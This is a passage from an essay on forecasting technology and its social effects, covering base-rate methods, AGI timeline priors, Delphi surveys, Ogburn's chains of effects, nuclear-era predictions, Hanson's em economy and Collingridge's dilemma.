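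The estimate also depends on which measure is used. AI Impacts found no clear sign that nuclear weapons gave more explosive power for the money, though its evidence was weak. A commenter in the discussion of *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* objected to choosing a measure and a period that make historical jumps disappear. The objection is fair for a military forecast, because an air force in 1945 cared about how much destruction one airplane could cause, and that increased enormously whatever the bomb cost.

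Only two of the ten events, nuclear weapons and the superconducting ceramic, came from a major change in basic science. The ceramic should worry anyone who uses a known-science baseline, because physicists had thought the accepted theory ruled out superconductors above about 30 kelvin, and in 1987 researchers found one that worked above 90 kelvin.

Some of the other jumps were easier to predict. Grace pointed out that a missile can only cross an ocean if it travels at several thousand miles an hour. Rockets were improving faster than airplanes, so someone who followed both could have predicted that delivery speed would jump once rockets had the range. The transatlantic flight was similar, since airplanes had been getting faster for years before any could fly that far.

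A jump in a measure does not always coincide with an upset to a social forecast. The *Great Eastern* ran at a loss for years and had little effect on how people traveled. Penicillin, on the other hand, caused no jump of even ten years in the American record of deaths from syphilis. The survey is therefore evidence that very large jumps happen, but not an estimate of how often they change society.

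### A goal that people can name

When people have been trying to do something for years without success, the simplest way to estimate their chances is a rule that the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out in the eighteenth century:

*chance of success on the next trial = (successes + 1) / (trials + 2)*

Laplace assumed that before the first trial, every success rate from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely. Each failure makes the high rates less likely, which lowers the estimated chance of success but never to zero.

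The forecaster of 1937 could have applied this to atomic energy. Suppose each year since Rutherford and Soddy's calculation of 1903 counts as a failed trial. After 34 failures, the chance of success in the next year is 1/36, or about 3 percent. The chance of 23 further failures is 35/36 × 36/37 × … × 57/58, which equals 35/58 because the numbers in between cancel. So, without using any physics, the forecaster could have put the chance that someone would release atomic energy by 1960 at 23/58, or about 40 percent, which was a much better forecast than "moonshine".

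But the answer depends on when the count starts. If it starts with Szilard's idea of a chain reaction in 1933, there were only four failures, and the chance rises to 82 percent. If it starts with the alchemists, who spent two thousand years trying to change one element into another, the chance falls to about 1 percent. A forecaster could defend any of these starting points, and the rule gives no way to choose between them.

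Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy ran into a related problem when he applied this kind of reasoning to artificial general intelligence. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), he wanted an estimate based on little more than how long researchers had been trying. His introduction to the work, *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)*, defines the goal as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money, and dates the field from a 1956 meeting at Dartmouth College.

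With no trials and no successes, Laplace's rule gives a chance of one half. Anyone who had used it in 1956 would have expected even odds of general intelligence within a year. Davidson therefore used a more general version of the rule, in which the forecaster chooses the chance of success on the first trial. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi informative priors* explains how it works, with each calendar year as one trial. In its simplest form,

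*chance of success next year = 1 / (failures so far + 1/p)*

where *p* is the chance for the first year. Setting *p* to one half gives Laplace's rule again for a goal that nobody has reached.

The estimate depends heavily on *p*. After 64 years of failure through 2020, the chance of success by the end of 2036 is 20 percent if *p* is a half, 9 percent if it is 1 in 100, 4 percent if it is 1 in 300, and 1.5 percent if it is 1 in 1,000. Davidson weighed several versions of the method and chose a central estimate of about 8 percent, though other choices he found plausible gave 1 to 18 percent. These numbers are now mostly of historical interest, because Davidson designed the method for forecasters with almost no direct evidence about what AI systems can do, and a forecaster in 2026 has a great deal.

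A forecast can count each year as a trial even if nothing special happens in it, just as an insurer can quote the chance of a fire per year. In the forum discussion of *Grokking semi informative priors over AI timelines*, one reader objected that it makes no sense to speak of a "first trial", and called the method useless. The reader is right that laboratories don't make one separate attempt each year, but the method doesn't require them to. Choosing a value for *p* is a more serious difficulty.

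To choose *p*, a forecaster has to decide which past goals resemble the one in question and when attempts at each began. Powered flight took centuries counting from the first drawings of wings, but only a few decades counting from serious experiments on gliders. Fusion power has taken eighty years so far. People also remember the goals that someone reached and forget many that everyone gave up, so a list made from memory tends to make success look too likely, and the formula can't correct for this. A forecaster who uses it should write down the comparable goals and the start date used for each, so that a critic can propose others and see how much the answer changes.

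### Asking experts for dates

The alternative to counting years is to ask people who know the subject. The most ambitious early attempt was the RAND Corporation's survey, whose results the Commission on the Year 2000 discussed. Gordon and Helmer (1964) described the survey in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*. They approached about 150 people and received answers from 82, roughly half of whom were RAND staff or consultants. They divided the participants into six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons.

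The experts never met, and each panel received four questionnaires about two months apart. The science panel first listed 49 inventions it considered both urgently needed and feasible within fifty years. The experts then estimated the year by which each invention had an even chance of happening. In later rounds, Gordon and Helmer told them the group's answers and asked those who disagreed to give reasons. They called this the Delphi technique and hoped it would spare people the pressure of arguing with a famous colleague in person.

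When Gordon and Helmer repeated questions, the range covering the middle half of the answers typically shrank to about five-eighths of its original width. But they had also reworded many questions, and some panel members had dropped out or joined. The median date for the widespread use of drugs to change personality moved from 2050 to 2000 and then to 1983 within a few months, so it is poor evidence of when that would happen.

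The median dates have now all passed for these examples:

| Development | Median date | Middle half of answers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide system of communications satellites | 1968 | 1967–1970 | In service by 1969 |
| Controlled fusion power | 1986 | 1980–2000 | No fusion plant was selling electricity by 2026 |
| Machine scoring above 150 on IQ tests printed in English | 1990 | 1984–2000 | None existed by 2000 |
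| Limited control of regional weather | 1990 | 1987–2000 | Nobody has achieved it reliably |
| General immunization against bacteria and viruses | 1994 | 1983–2000 | Nobody has achieved it |
| Correcting some hereditary defects by altering genes | 2000 | 1990–2010 | Doctors in Paris reported success in 2000 |

Because each date was supposed to have an even chance, about half the predictions should have come true on time. Mullins's low score for the survey suggests that far fewer did, although the predictions are too vaguely worded to score exactly. For example, the experts expected "reliable" weather forecasts by 1975, but nobody can say in which year forecasts became reliable.

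The experts did best on satellites, which engineers were already building. In space travel, they expected a permanent moon base by 1984 and people on Mars by 2000. No law of physics prevented either, but the United States stopped sending people to the moon in 1972 because its government no longer wanted to pay for it. Farmer and Lafond also cautioned that experts may share the same sources, follow one another or have something to sell. For several decades, forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three.

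Gordon and Helmer claimed little precision for their dates. They found that the middle half of the answers usually spanned about as many years as lay between the study and the median date. If the median was 2000, half the experts would typically answer between 1988 and 2024. They also admitted that a study like theirs could not hope to uncover "unexpected, spectacular, unanticipated breakthroughs". They had asked the science panel for breakthroughs that nobody could extrapolate from existing technology, but the panel could list only those its members could imagine.

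### A discovery that nobody has named

To account for discoveries that no panel would list, a forecaster can use a **base rate**, which is how often a kind of event has happened in comparable past periods. Suppose, as an invented example, that discoveries serious enough to upset a certain kind of forecast have happened about once every fifty years. The chance of one in any given year is then about 2 percent, and the chance of going ten years without one is about 82 percent (0.98^10).

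For a whole forecast, the years to count are those exposed to new discoveries, which are the length of the forecast minus the lag:

*chance of an upset = 1 − exp(−rate × (length of forecast − lag))*

Here *exp* is the exponential function, which does the repeated multiplication without dividing time into separate years. A thirty-year forecast with a twenty-year lag has 10 exposed years, so the chance is 1 − exp(−0.02 × 10), or 18 percent. If the lag is seven years, about the time from the discovery of fission to the bomb, there are 23 exposed years and the chance is 37 percent. The forecast made in 1937 about 1960 has 17 exposed years, which gives a chance of 29 percent.

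If lags vary, a forecaster shouldn't simply put the average into the formula. Suppose that half of all upsetting discoveries take 7 years to have an effect and half take 41, roughly the times for nuclear weapons and nuclear power. The average is 24 years, which leaves six exposed years in a thirty-year forecast and gives a chance of 11 percent. But only the fast discoveries can have an effect within thirty years, and they have 23 years in which to arrive. At half the usual rate, the chance that at least one arrives in those 23 years is 21 percent, nearly twice as high.

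The rate is a much larger source of uncertainty. Suppose a forecaster searched the last hundred years, found two upsetting discoveries, and missed none. The best single guess is one every fifty years, but the usual 95 percent range runs from one every fourteen years to one every four hundred. With 23 exposed years, the chance of an upset would be 81 percent at the high rate and 5 percent at the low one.

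The calculation also depends on the rate staying the same. If twice as many researchers make twice as many upsetting discoveries, the chance rises from 37 to 60 percent. Discoveries lead to one another, as the neutron led to fission within seven years, so a forecaster who has just seen one should perhaps expect the next sooner. A forecaster can also count some discoveries twice. People had talked about atomic energy for decades before fission was discovered in 1938, so if fission is one of the two past discoveries in the count, the rate already covers some goals that people could name. Adding separate odds for fusion power or a cure for aging will then exaggerate the total.

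In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated a one in thirty chance that unforeseen risks from human activity will cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential) in the next hundred years. He gave the same chance to engineered pandemics and about one-thirtieth of it to nuclear war, and he put the total risk from all sources at about one in six. The book contains no count from which anyone could derive the one-in-thirty figure. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes his warning that his numbers are meant to show the right order of magnitude, not a precise probability.

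Ord's figure of one in thirty is far too low to use as the chance that a discovery will upset an ordinary forecast, because very few discoveries could end humanity's prospects. Spread evenly over the century, it comes to less than 1 percent for 23 years. Forecasters can still adopt Ord's practice of including an estimate for unforeseen risks. Someone who lists only named dangers in effect gives all the others a probability of zero, which is harder to defend than Ord's figure.

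### Whether the unimagined can have a probability

Many people would object to putting any number on the chance of a discovery that upsets the forecast. In 1937 the economist John Maynard Keynes wrote that there was no scientific basis for calculating the probability of such things as a European war or the obsolescence of a new invention. A discovery that nobody has conceived looks even harder to assign a probability, because it seems impossible to give odds on something without being able to say what it is. Popper's argument about future knowledge makes the objection seem stronger, since it implies that nobody could describe the discovery in advance.

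A forecaster who can't describe a future discovery can still describe the class of events it belongs to and estimate a probability for that class. An insurer doesn't know what accidents its customers will have next year, but it can estimate how many will have one. Turing and the statistician I. J. Good used their codebreaking work in the Second World War to develop what is now a standard method for estimating the chance of encountering a kind of thing that nobody has seen. If a naturalist nets a hundred butterflies and finds six species represented by exactly one specimen each, the chance that the next butterfly will belong to a species not yet in the collection is about 6 percent, although the naturalist can't say what it will look like.

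This answers the claim that such a probability is meaningless, but it doesn't show that forecasters can estimate it well. The naturalist's estimate works because the next butterfly comes from the same meadow as the others, whereas researchers keep moving to new subjects with new instruments. An insurer has thousands of similar customers, new results every year and a clear definition of an accident. A forecaster of world politics may have two or three past cases, and will have chosen them knowing how they turned out. Keynes was right that such evidence can't produce the kind of probability an insurer has.

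The forecaster can improve the count by defining the event before looking for examples. "A great discovery" is a poor definition, because relativity would qualify and it upset hardly any social forecasts in its first thirty years. "A discovery, made after the forecast, that changed which countries could defeat which others" is much better. The forecaster should then check periods of equal length, including those in which nothing happened, and count how many contained such a discovery. Two people who do this separately will probably disagree about some cases, and the gap between their totals roughly indicates how much the definition matters.

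### Using the estimate

A general staff in 1937 could have used the 29 percent figure to correct its confidence. Suppose its planners were 80 percent sure of their forecast for 1960 if no upsetting discovery occurred. The chance of no such discovery was 71 percent, so the chance that the forecast would hold for the reasons they gave was 0.71 × 0.80, or 57 percent. Even if the forecast were certain to come true by luck after any such discovery, that would add only 29 percentage points, limiting their total confidence to 86 percent.

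The staff could also have used the figure to choose between plans. France was spending heavily on fixed fortifications meant to last for decades. A 29 percent risk would justify paying something extra for forces that an army can reorganize, and paying a few physicists to report each year on anything new. So would a risk of 20 or 40 percent. The estimate is too rough to support a decision that would change between 27 and 29 percent.

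Planners could not have learned from the 29 percent estimate that they should buy uranium, because it didn't specify what the discovery would be or which countries would benefit. The 71 percent chance of no such discovery would not have justified ignoring the possibility, since people insure their houses against much smaller risks. Fission was discovered the next year, but that single outcome couldn't test the estimate, because events with a 29 percent chance should happen fairly often. Only a long series of such estimates, made in advance and scored together, could show whether the forecaster's rates were any good.

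*The Utility of Long-Term Forecasting*, a paper from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, proposed judging forecasts by how well they separate genuine uncertainty from avoidable uncertainty. Some of the uncertainty about atomic energy in 1937 was avoidable. The planners could have read Ida Noddack's suggestion that heavy nuclei might split and asked a chemist how much it would cost to check. A forecaster should do this research before turning to a base rate, because a week spent reading about a named possibility may change the estimate far more than any adjustment to the formula.

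## Working out the social effects of a given capability

Even if the planners of 1937 had known exactly what an atomic bomb could do and which governments would have one by 1960, they would still have had to work out how it would change armies, cities and relations between countries. Many forecasts start with the capability already known.

According to Godin, William Ogburn said that members of a changing society should care about trends in the social effects of technology rather than in technology itself. In 1946 Ogburn and two colleagues published *The Social Effects of Aviation*, which covered leisure, family life, population, cities and international relations.

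### Ogburn's chains

Duncan (1959), in *William Fielding Ogburn*, described how Ogburn worked from an invention to its effects. As a list of steps, the procedure is:

1. List the uses people will make of the invention.
2. For each use, list the habits that people will change.
3. For each changed habit, list what else will change because of it. A **derivative effect** is a social change that comes from an earlier effect of an invention, not directly from the invention.
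4. Continue from each derivative effect to the next, and expect the invention's influence to weaken each time.

Ogburn and S. Colum Gilfillan once listed 150 effects of radio and similar inventions. Ogburn also worked in the other direction, starting with an institution such as the family and looking for inventions that affected it.

They also distinguished an invention's effect from its use. Godin quotes Gilfillan's definition, which amounts to a subtraction:

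*effect = what people did with the invention − what they would have done without it, using substitutes*

If a salesman who flew from New York to Chicago in 1946 would otherwise have taken the overnight train, the airplane's effect was only the hours he saved and what he did with them, even though he flew the whole way.

Ogburn knew that a forecast could go wrong at the first step, estimating how much people will use a technology. In a 1947 article, reprinted in part in Litwin Books' *An illustration of the difficulty of being a good futurist*, he discussed machines that would print a newspaper at home from a radio signal. He couldn't tell how much people would use them, because they could get a printed paper cheaply by mail or messenger.

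He was less careful about aviation and population. He forecast that aviation would slow population growth, through a chain with four links:

1. Manufacturers sell airplanes that ordinary families can afford. In the 1930s Eugene Vidal, the head of the government's Bureau of Air Commerce, had promoted a $700 airplane, which would have cost about as much as a good car.
2. Many families buy one and spend their money and free time on it.
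3. These families put the airplane ahead of having another child.
4. The population grows more slowly.

The first step in the predicted chain never happened, because nobody sold a family airplane at that price in large numbers. Even around 1980, Americans had only about one private aircraft for every thousand people. Births also rose, contrary to the forecast, from 2.9 million in 1945 to 4.3 million in 1957. If the cheap airplane had arrived, this much larger change, which had other causes, would have hidden its effect on births. Ogburn had himself warned in 1937 that one tendency may cancel another.

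The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *The Social and Cultural History of Aviation and Spaceflight* judges the book more favorably. It credits Ogburn with restraint at a time of misguided optimism, because he relied on what ordinary people thought and felt about flying rather than on the industry's promoters. He may have deserved that credit for his estimates of how much people would fly, but a forecast that begins with a cautious estimate can still go wrong in the three steps that follow.

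### How quickly an effect weakens

Ogburn tried to quantify how an invention's influence weakens with each successive derivative change. He wrote that if four influences converge on the first derivative change, a single invention has one-fourth of the influence, and that if six converge on the second, the original invention's influence is one-tenth.

The Dodgers baseball team's move from Brooklyn to Los Angeles in 1958 is a case to which this can be applied. Until the late 1950s no major-league team played on the Pacific coast, because a train from New York took more than two days. Airlines cut the journey to less than half a day, and teams got used to flying. At least three other influences contributed to the move. California's population was growing fast, Los Angeles offered land for a stadium, and the team's owner couldn't get the site he wanted in Brooklyn. By Ogburn's rule, the airplane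 had a quarter of the influence.

A bar near the old stadium then lost its customers. Suppose the team's departure was one of six equal influences on the bar. The airplane's share should then be a quarter of a sixth, or 1/24. Ogburn seems to have reached one in ten by adding four and six, which treats all ten influences as if they acted directly on the bar.

Even the corrected arithmetic has a problem, because an event often needs every one of its causes, and forecasters then can't divide the credit among them. Without airplanes the league could hardly have run a schedule with teams on both coasts, so on Gilfillan's definition the airplane accounts for the entire move. The offer of land may have been just as necessary, in which case it accounts for the entire move too.

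Ogburn's idea is partly right, because a longer chain has more links that can fail. If each link has an 80 percent chance of holding, given that the earlier links held, a chain of four links has a 41 percent chance of holding (0.8⁴) and a chain of eight has a 17 percent chance.

Ogburn and his coauthors argued in the aviation book that an effect is more certain if many other inventions also tend to produce it. Suppose three four-link chains could each produce the same result, and each has a 41 percent chance of doing so. If the chains are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.59³, or about 79 percent. Afterwards, though, it is hard to tell which invention was responsible.

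One of Ogburn's own forecasts was less likely to fail because it didn't depend on the effects of any particular machine. Duncan reports that Ogburn expected average family income in the United States, after inflation, to double between 1950 and the end of the century. Ogburn assumed that technology would continue to develop and ignored possible catastrophes. Incomes somewhat more than doubled.

### What people expected from the atomic bomb

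Ogburn's article "Sociology and the Atom" appeared in January 1946, five months after Hiroshima. Duncan counted it among the writings in which Ogburn was willing to reason deductively because he had little data. Ogburn considered the dispersal of cities as one adjustment to the bomb.

Dudley's thesis *Defensive dispersal and the nuclear imperative in postwar planning* lists city planners, architects, atomic scientists and military strategists among the many other advocates of dispersal. They reasoned that crowded cities were tempting targets, so people and industry should move to small satellite towns. The economists Jacob Marschak and Lawrence Klein and the physicist Edward Teller wrote about the idea together in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in April 1946 (listed by JF Ptak Science Books, 2010). A memorandum called *Dispersal of Population, Government and Industries* started from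 the extreme case, in which every town of 10,000 or more people would break up. It counted 66 million Americans in such towns and assumed that the country's industries needed all 66 million.

Americans did spread out in the 1950s, when the suburban population grew by nearly half and that of the central cities by about a tenth. But under Gilfillan's subtraction, most of this can't be credited to the bomb, since cars, government-backed mortgages and the baby boom would have filled the suburbs anyway. Some people did move because of the bomb. JF Ptak Science Books lists a *New York Times* article of August 1950 on how city people's fear of bombs was helping the market for rural property. On the whole, though, the advocates of dispersal were right that people would spread out but wrong about the cause. They also didn't get the compact, separate towns they wanted, because most suburbs joined on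 to the city.

Forecasts that the bomb would lead to world government were less accurate. In November 1945 Albert Einstein proposed that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union found a world government and give it the secret of the bomb. Many supporters of the idea warned, more than predicted, that nations would either unite or destroy one another. Neither has happened. The Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy in 1946, and later treaties provided for inspectors but left governments in charge of their own weapons.

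Bernard Brodie, a Yale political scientist who had been working on naval strategy, disliked this kind of reasoning. In a passage reprinted in Arms Control Wonk's *Brodie at the Beginning* (2014), he complained that most people the public listened to treated war and obliteration as the same thing, and concluded that humanity must be either obsolete or ready for a perfect world. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Brodie and the Bomb*, he started a book about nuclear strategy within days of Hiroshima. He edited *The Absolute Weapon*, and he and his four coauthors had a preliminary draft by February 15, 1946.

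Brodie's argument can be set out as a chain:

1. One to ten bombs can destroy any city.
2. A defense therefore has to stop nearly every bomb. On the best day of the defense of London against German flying bombs in 1944, the defenders shot down 97 out of 101. If the other four had carried atomic bombs, Brodie wrote, the survivors would not have thought much of the record.
3. No defense is likely to be that good, so a government can't rely on one.
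4. It can threaten to strike back, and needs forces that will survive an attack in order to do so.
5. An enemy who expects retaliation will hesitate to attack.

In *Implications for Military Policy* (1946), Brodie concluded that although the military had until then existed mainly to win wars, "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them." He added that it could have almost no other useful purpose.

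This was by far the best forecast of the group. The United States and the Soviet Union came to depend on the threat of retaliation, and they never fought a large war against each other. Brodie also expected countries other than the United States, Britain and Canada to be able to make bombs in quantity within five to ten years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949 and had a substantial stock by the mid-1950s. He was wrong that armed forces would have almost no other useful purpose, since the United States soon fought long wars in Korea and Vietnam. But he did say that the bomb might deter direct attacks on great powers without preventing the political crises that usually lead to war (quoted in Arms Control Wonk, 2012).

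It is harder to say whether the bomb caused the peace between the great powers. Gilfillan's subtraction requires knowing what American and Soviet leaders would have done without nuclear weapons, and they might have avoided another world war because they remembered the last one. Brodie correctly forecast a policy, and the outcome supports but doesn't prove his view of how it would work.

Brodie's chain probably held up better than the others because fewer of its links depended on what millions of people would choose. The first three links were mostly about physics and the performance of air defenses, and the last two required only that a few governments want to survive.

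In *Atomic Energy in the Coming Era* (1945), the science writer David Dietz expected drivers to travel for a year on a pellet of atomic fuel the size of a vitamin pill. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the United States Atomic Energy Commission, predicted electricity "too cheap to meter". As Quartz points out, nuclear power was instead among the most expensive sources of electricity in the late twentieth century.

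Dietz was right about the energy in the fuel. A kilogram of fissioned uranium releases more than two million times as much heat as a kilogram of coal. But a car reactor would need tons of shielding to protect the people inside. And the discovery of fission lowered only the cost of fuel, while a household also pays for the power station, the wires and the staff. If fuel accounts for a quarter of the bill, free fuel would reduce the bill by at most a quarter, and by less if the new power station costs more than the old one.

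### Wise's count of American predictions

A few famous forecasts can't show how often people get effects wrong. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared many more American predictions with what happened. According to *The Seer-Sucker Theory* (Armstrong, 1980), the sample was 1,556 published predictions, some about new technologies and others about their effects.

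Wise found that fewer than half of the predictions had come true or were coming true. This standard was fairly generous, since it counted predictions that were not yet fully realized, and a prediction from 1890 had had more than eighty years to come true. Predictions of technology's effects were significantly less accurate than predictions of the technologies themselves.

Forecasters could have obtained this result even if they were good at tracing effects. Suppose that 45 percent of the technologies they expected arrived, and that 80 percent of the effects they predicted for those technologies occurred. Only 36 percent of all their predicted effects would then come true, since a technology that never arrives has no effects. To measure skill at tracing effects alone, a researcher would have to score only the predictions about technologies that people adopted.

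Wise also found no significant difference in accuracy between predictions of change and predictions of no change. A forecast that families, cities or working hours will stay as they are therefore needs as much justification as a forecast that they will change.

Wise concluded that forecasters' accuracy was at best weakly related to general technical expertise and unrelated to expertise in the particular subject. Armstrong describes the same study but says that people with experience in the relevant field did a little better than outsiders. Even if Armstrong is right, a specialist's opinion about social effects is not worth paying much extra for.

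Choosing a shorter period or a better method may help more. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, 2013) tested nine attributes of forecasts and found that only two made a statistically significant difference to accuracy. Quantitative forecasts were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-term forecasts more accurate than long-term ones. Mullins, in her study for Bryce Space and Technology, found no decline in accuracy over longer periods, but she allowed a wider margin of error for them. Both studies mainly concern whether an event happened on time, so they provide little evidence about how far a forecaster can usefully extend a chain of social effects.

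### Why effects are harder to predict than devices

To predict the effects of a more powerful motor, an engineer has to know both what it can do and what people will want to do with it.

In the 1920s, many educated people expected electric power to break up the cities. According to Invention & Technology's *The Industrial Revolution That Never Came*, they reasoned that steam had gathered workers around central engines, but electric motors and long transmission lines would let manufacturers put small workshops anywhere. Gifford Pinchot, the governor of Pennsylvania, told state legislators in 1925 that electricity could reverse the growth of slums and mass factory labor. The writer Lewis Mumford expected small automatic plants in pleasant places.

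Henry Ford tried dispersing production. By 1924 he had small water-powered factories in villages near Detroit, including one where 17 men made screws and carburetor parts and another where 350 made engine valves. He claimed that costs were lower than in his main plant, but according to *Invention & Technology*, the village factories would probably have shown a loss if he had counted unused property and unfinished projects. Other manufacturers used electric motors to run very large factories more efficiently. Electricity made dispersal possible but not necessary, and the forecasters had assumed that manufacturers would share their desire for it.

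The same device can also have different social effects under different institutions. France built most of its nuclear plants to a design licensed from an American company, under a single state-owned utility, and by 1990 got about three-quarters of its electricity from them. The United States, with dozens of utilities and many different plant designs, got about a fifth. Italy closed its reactors after a referendum in 1987. Someone in 1946 could not have predicted these three results from even a perfect description of the reactor.

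Later inventions can invalidate a chain of reasoning that was sound at the start. The satellite towns proposed in 1946 made some sense against a bomb like the one dropped on Hiroshima, which caused severe damage to about a mile from the center. In 1952 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb about 700 times as powerful. The radius of blast damage grows roughly with the cube root of a bomb's power, so severe damage could now reach about nine miles, far enough to include many of the proposed towns. The dispersal plans assumed that knowledge about bombs would stay much the same, and it did so for less than seven years.

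People can also react to the forecast. Popper called this the "Oedipus effect", after the Greek king whose parents abandoned him because of a prophecy and so helped to fulfill it. Brodie may have helped fulfill his own forecast, because he went on to advise the Air Force and work at the RAND Corporation, where he could argue for the strategy he had predicted. Conversely, people may prevent something because a forecaster warned them about it, which makes the forecast look wrong even though it was useful. Astronomers' forecasts don't change a comet's path, but city people bought country houses in 1950 because of forecasts of an attack that never came.

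### Hanson's society of emulated minds

In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson made an unusually thorough attempt to work out the social effects of a single assumed technology. An "em", short for emulation, is a person's brain copied in enough detail that a computer running the copy behaves as that person would. Hanson assumed that ems would become cheap before anyone built human-level AI by another method. He then applied standard results from economics and other social sciences, on the principle that a forecaster who changes one assumption about the world should keep the others unless there is a reason to change them.

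His argument about wages illustrates the method:

1. An owner of computers can copy a skilled worker as easily as any other file.
2. Suppose it costs $1 an hour to run a copy, and employers will pay $10 an hour for its work.
3. Owners make more copies, because each one earns a profit of $9 an hour.
4. The growing number of workers drives the wage down, until it is only slightly above $1.

From this and similar arguments, Hanson predicted a population made up mostly of copies of a few hundred exceptionally productive people. The copies would live in a few dense cities and run much faster than human brains. He expected their economy to double every month or so. Ordinary humans would no longer be able to earn a living by working, but those with investments could become rich.

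The wage argument is a good conditional projection because it uses a familiar mechanism and a critic can see what would stop that mechanism from working. A law limiting the number of copies would keep wages up, as would an agreement among the people whose brains had been copied. Hanson mostly assumed that competition would overcome such limits, which is a claim about governments rather than computers.

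Some critics thought Hanson had changed too little. Bryan Caplan, a fellow economist at George Mason University, argued that owners would select the most docile people to copy and that the ems would in effect be slaves. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander, in a 2016 review, thought Hanson's world was not strange enough, because anyone who can run a mind on a computer may soon learn to alter it. If so, research about human workers would become a poor guide. Hanson's partial answer was that brains might remain too tangled to redesign for some time, even if people could copy them. Most of the book depends on this further assumption about future knowledge.

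Another objection is about the order in which technologies arrive. Machine learning has advanced much faster than brain emulation since 2016, and nobody has come close to emulating a human brain. This makes the book less likely to be right about the next major change in society, but it doesn't weaken the inference from cheap copying to low wages, which would apply to any worker that owners could copy at will.

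Hanson's results are also less secure for customs than for wages. To describe em friendships, religion and swearing, he had to rely on correlations among existing human societies, and no one can check whether a correlation between, say, income and religious belief would hold among people who can copy themselves. Ogburn's expectation of weakening influence applies here too. A reader can reasonably take the chapters on labor seriously and treat those on manners as illustrations.

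### Collingridge's dilemma

Ogburn hoped that the long delay before an invention came into wide use would give governments time to prepare. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge explained why they often can't use that time. While a technology is new, people could change it easily, but they don't yet know which of its effects will be harmful. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

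David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* gives the example of a British royal commission that examined the motor car in the first decade of the twentieth century. Its members thought the most serious problem was the dust that cars threw up from unpaved roads. They could have restricted cars easily, but had no way to foresee traffic jams, suburbs or a hundred thousand deaths. By the time these effects were obvious, people had arranged their homes and jobs around the car.

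The history of nuclear power is similar. The United States Navy chose a water-cooled reactor because it suited submarines, and the first large American civilian plant, which opened in 1957, used the same type. Utilities then ordered dozens of related plants before anyone had run one long enough to know what it would cost. By the 1970s, companies, regulators and engineers had experience with this design and little with any other.

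The dilemma is more severe for some technologies than for others. Use of certain gases in refrigerators and spray cans had grown for decades before scientists warned in 1974 that the gases could destroy the ozone layer. Governments agreed on limits in 1987, and rich countries had ended most production by 1996. They could do so because chemical companies had found substitutes that worked in much the same equipment. A forecaster can therefore ask early how hard a technology would be to replace, even without knowing what harm it will do.

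Because people will make mistakes when predicting a technology's effects, Collingridge advised them to prefer technologies that make such mistakes quick to notice and cheap to correct. A city unsure about electric buses can lease twenty for five years instead of rebuilding all its depots. It will learn more about passengers and batteries from running those buses than from predicting a longer chain of effects.

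### Checking each link

Forecasters can find the weak points in a chain by asking, at every link, what else would have to stay the same for it to hold. Take the health ministry that is planning heart surgery for 2045, and suppose that researchers have now found a drug that prevents clogged arteries. The ministry might conclude that its new operating theaters will stand empty. That conclusion depends on four links:

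| Link | What would have to stay the same |
|---|---|
| The drug works, so doctors prescribe it widely | The health service's willingness to pay for treating people who feel well |
| Doctors prescribe it, so fewer people develop heart disease | Diet, smoking and exercise, and patients' readiness to take a pill every day for decades |
| Fewer people have heart disease, so fewer have surgery | How ill a patient has to be before surgeons operate |
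| Fewer people have heart surgery, so theaters stand empty | The demand for every other kind of operation |

For each link, the forecaster should ask whether the invention might change it. People who know that a pill protects their arteries may eat worse, which would weaken the second link. Surgeons with free time may operate on milder cases, which would weaken the third. The fourth is the least likely to hold, because people who no longer die of heart disease will live long enough to need new hips and cancer surgery.

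The forecaster should then estimate how much each failure would matter. If half the patients stop taking the pill, the number of operations may still fall, but by less. If demand for other surgery rises, the conclusion that theaters will be empty is wrong even though every earlier step was correct. The ministry could therefore still build the theaters, as long as surgeons can use them for more than heart operations.

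## Deciding how to treat the worst possible uses

The ministry's forecast for 2045 also assumes that the country will still have hospitals, surgeons and a government to pay them, although its table leaves this assumption out. Most long-range forecasts assume at least this much. The forecasters know that nine governments own nuclear weapons, but they write as though none will use them.

### Forecasts that leave out disaster

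John Maynard Keynes made the assumption openly in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930). He argued that, "assuming no important wars and no important increase in population", people might solve the economic problem, meaning the struggle for subsistence, within a hundred years, or at least have a solution in sight. He thought the pace would depend on control of population, the determination to avoid wars and civil conflict, trust in science, and the rate of saving.

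Both of Keynes's conditions failed. The Second World War, which began nine years after he wrote, killed more than 60 million people, and the world's population has quadrupled since 1930. But he had also predicted, without repeating the conditions, that living standards in the advanced countries would be four to eight times as high after a century. Income per person in Britain and the United States had more than quadrupled by 2018. Keynes had excluded more than he needed to, since even a world war didn't ruin his forecast of incomes, though a much larger war might have.

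The United Nations makes the assumption less openly in its population projections. The UN Population Division's *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) attributes about 66 million deaths between 1950 and 2023 to crises, including 20.5 million to conflict, 20.6 million to famine and 18.5 million to Covid-19. For the future, however, life expectancy "was generally assumed to increase over the projection period". The statisticians estimated how fast it would rise from the gains made since 1950, leaving out 2020 and 2021 for every country because of the pandemic. The remaining years include many wars but no nuclear war. The statisticians drew 10,000 possible paths for each country from this record, and few if any are likely to resemble the aftermath of a nuclear war.

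An older projection went much further ahead, to 2300. According to UN News' *World population in 2300 could stabilize at 9 billion, UN estimates*, the population that year would be 9 billion if women averaged about two children, 2.3 billion if they averaged a quarter of a child fewer, and 36.4 billion if they averaged a quarter of a child more. The projections covered a sixteenfold difference caused by births but didn't include possible wars over those three centuries.

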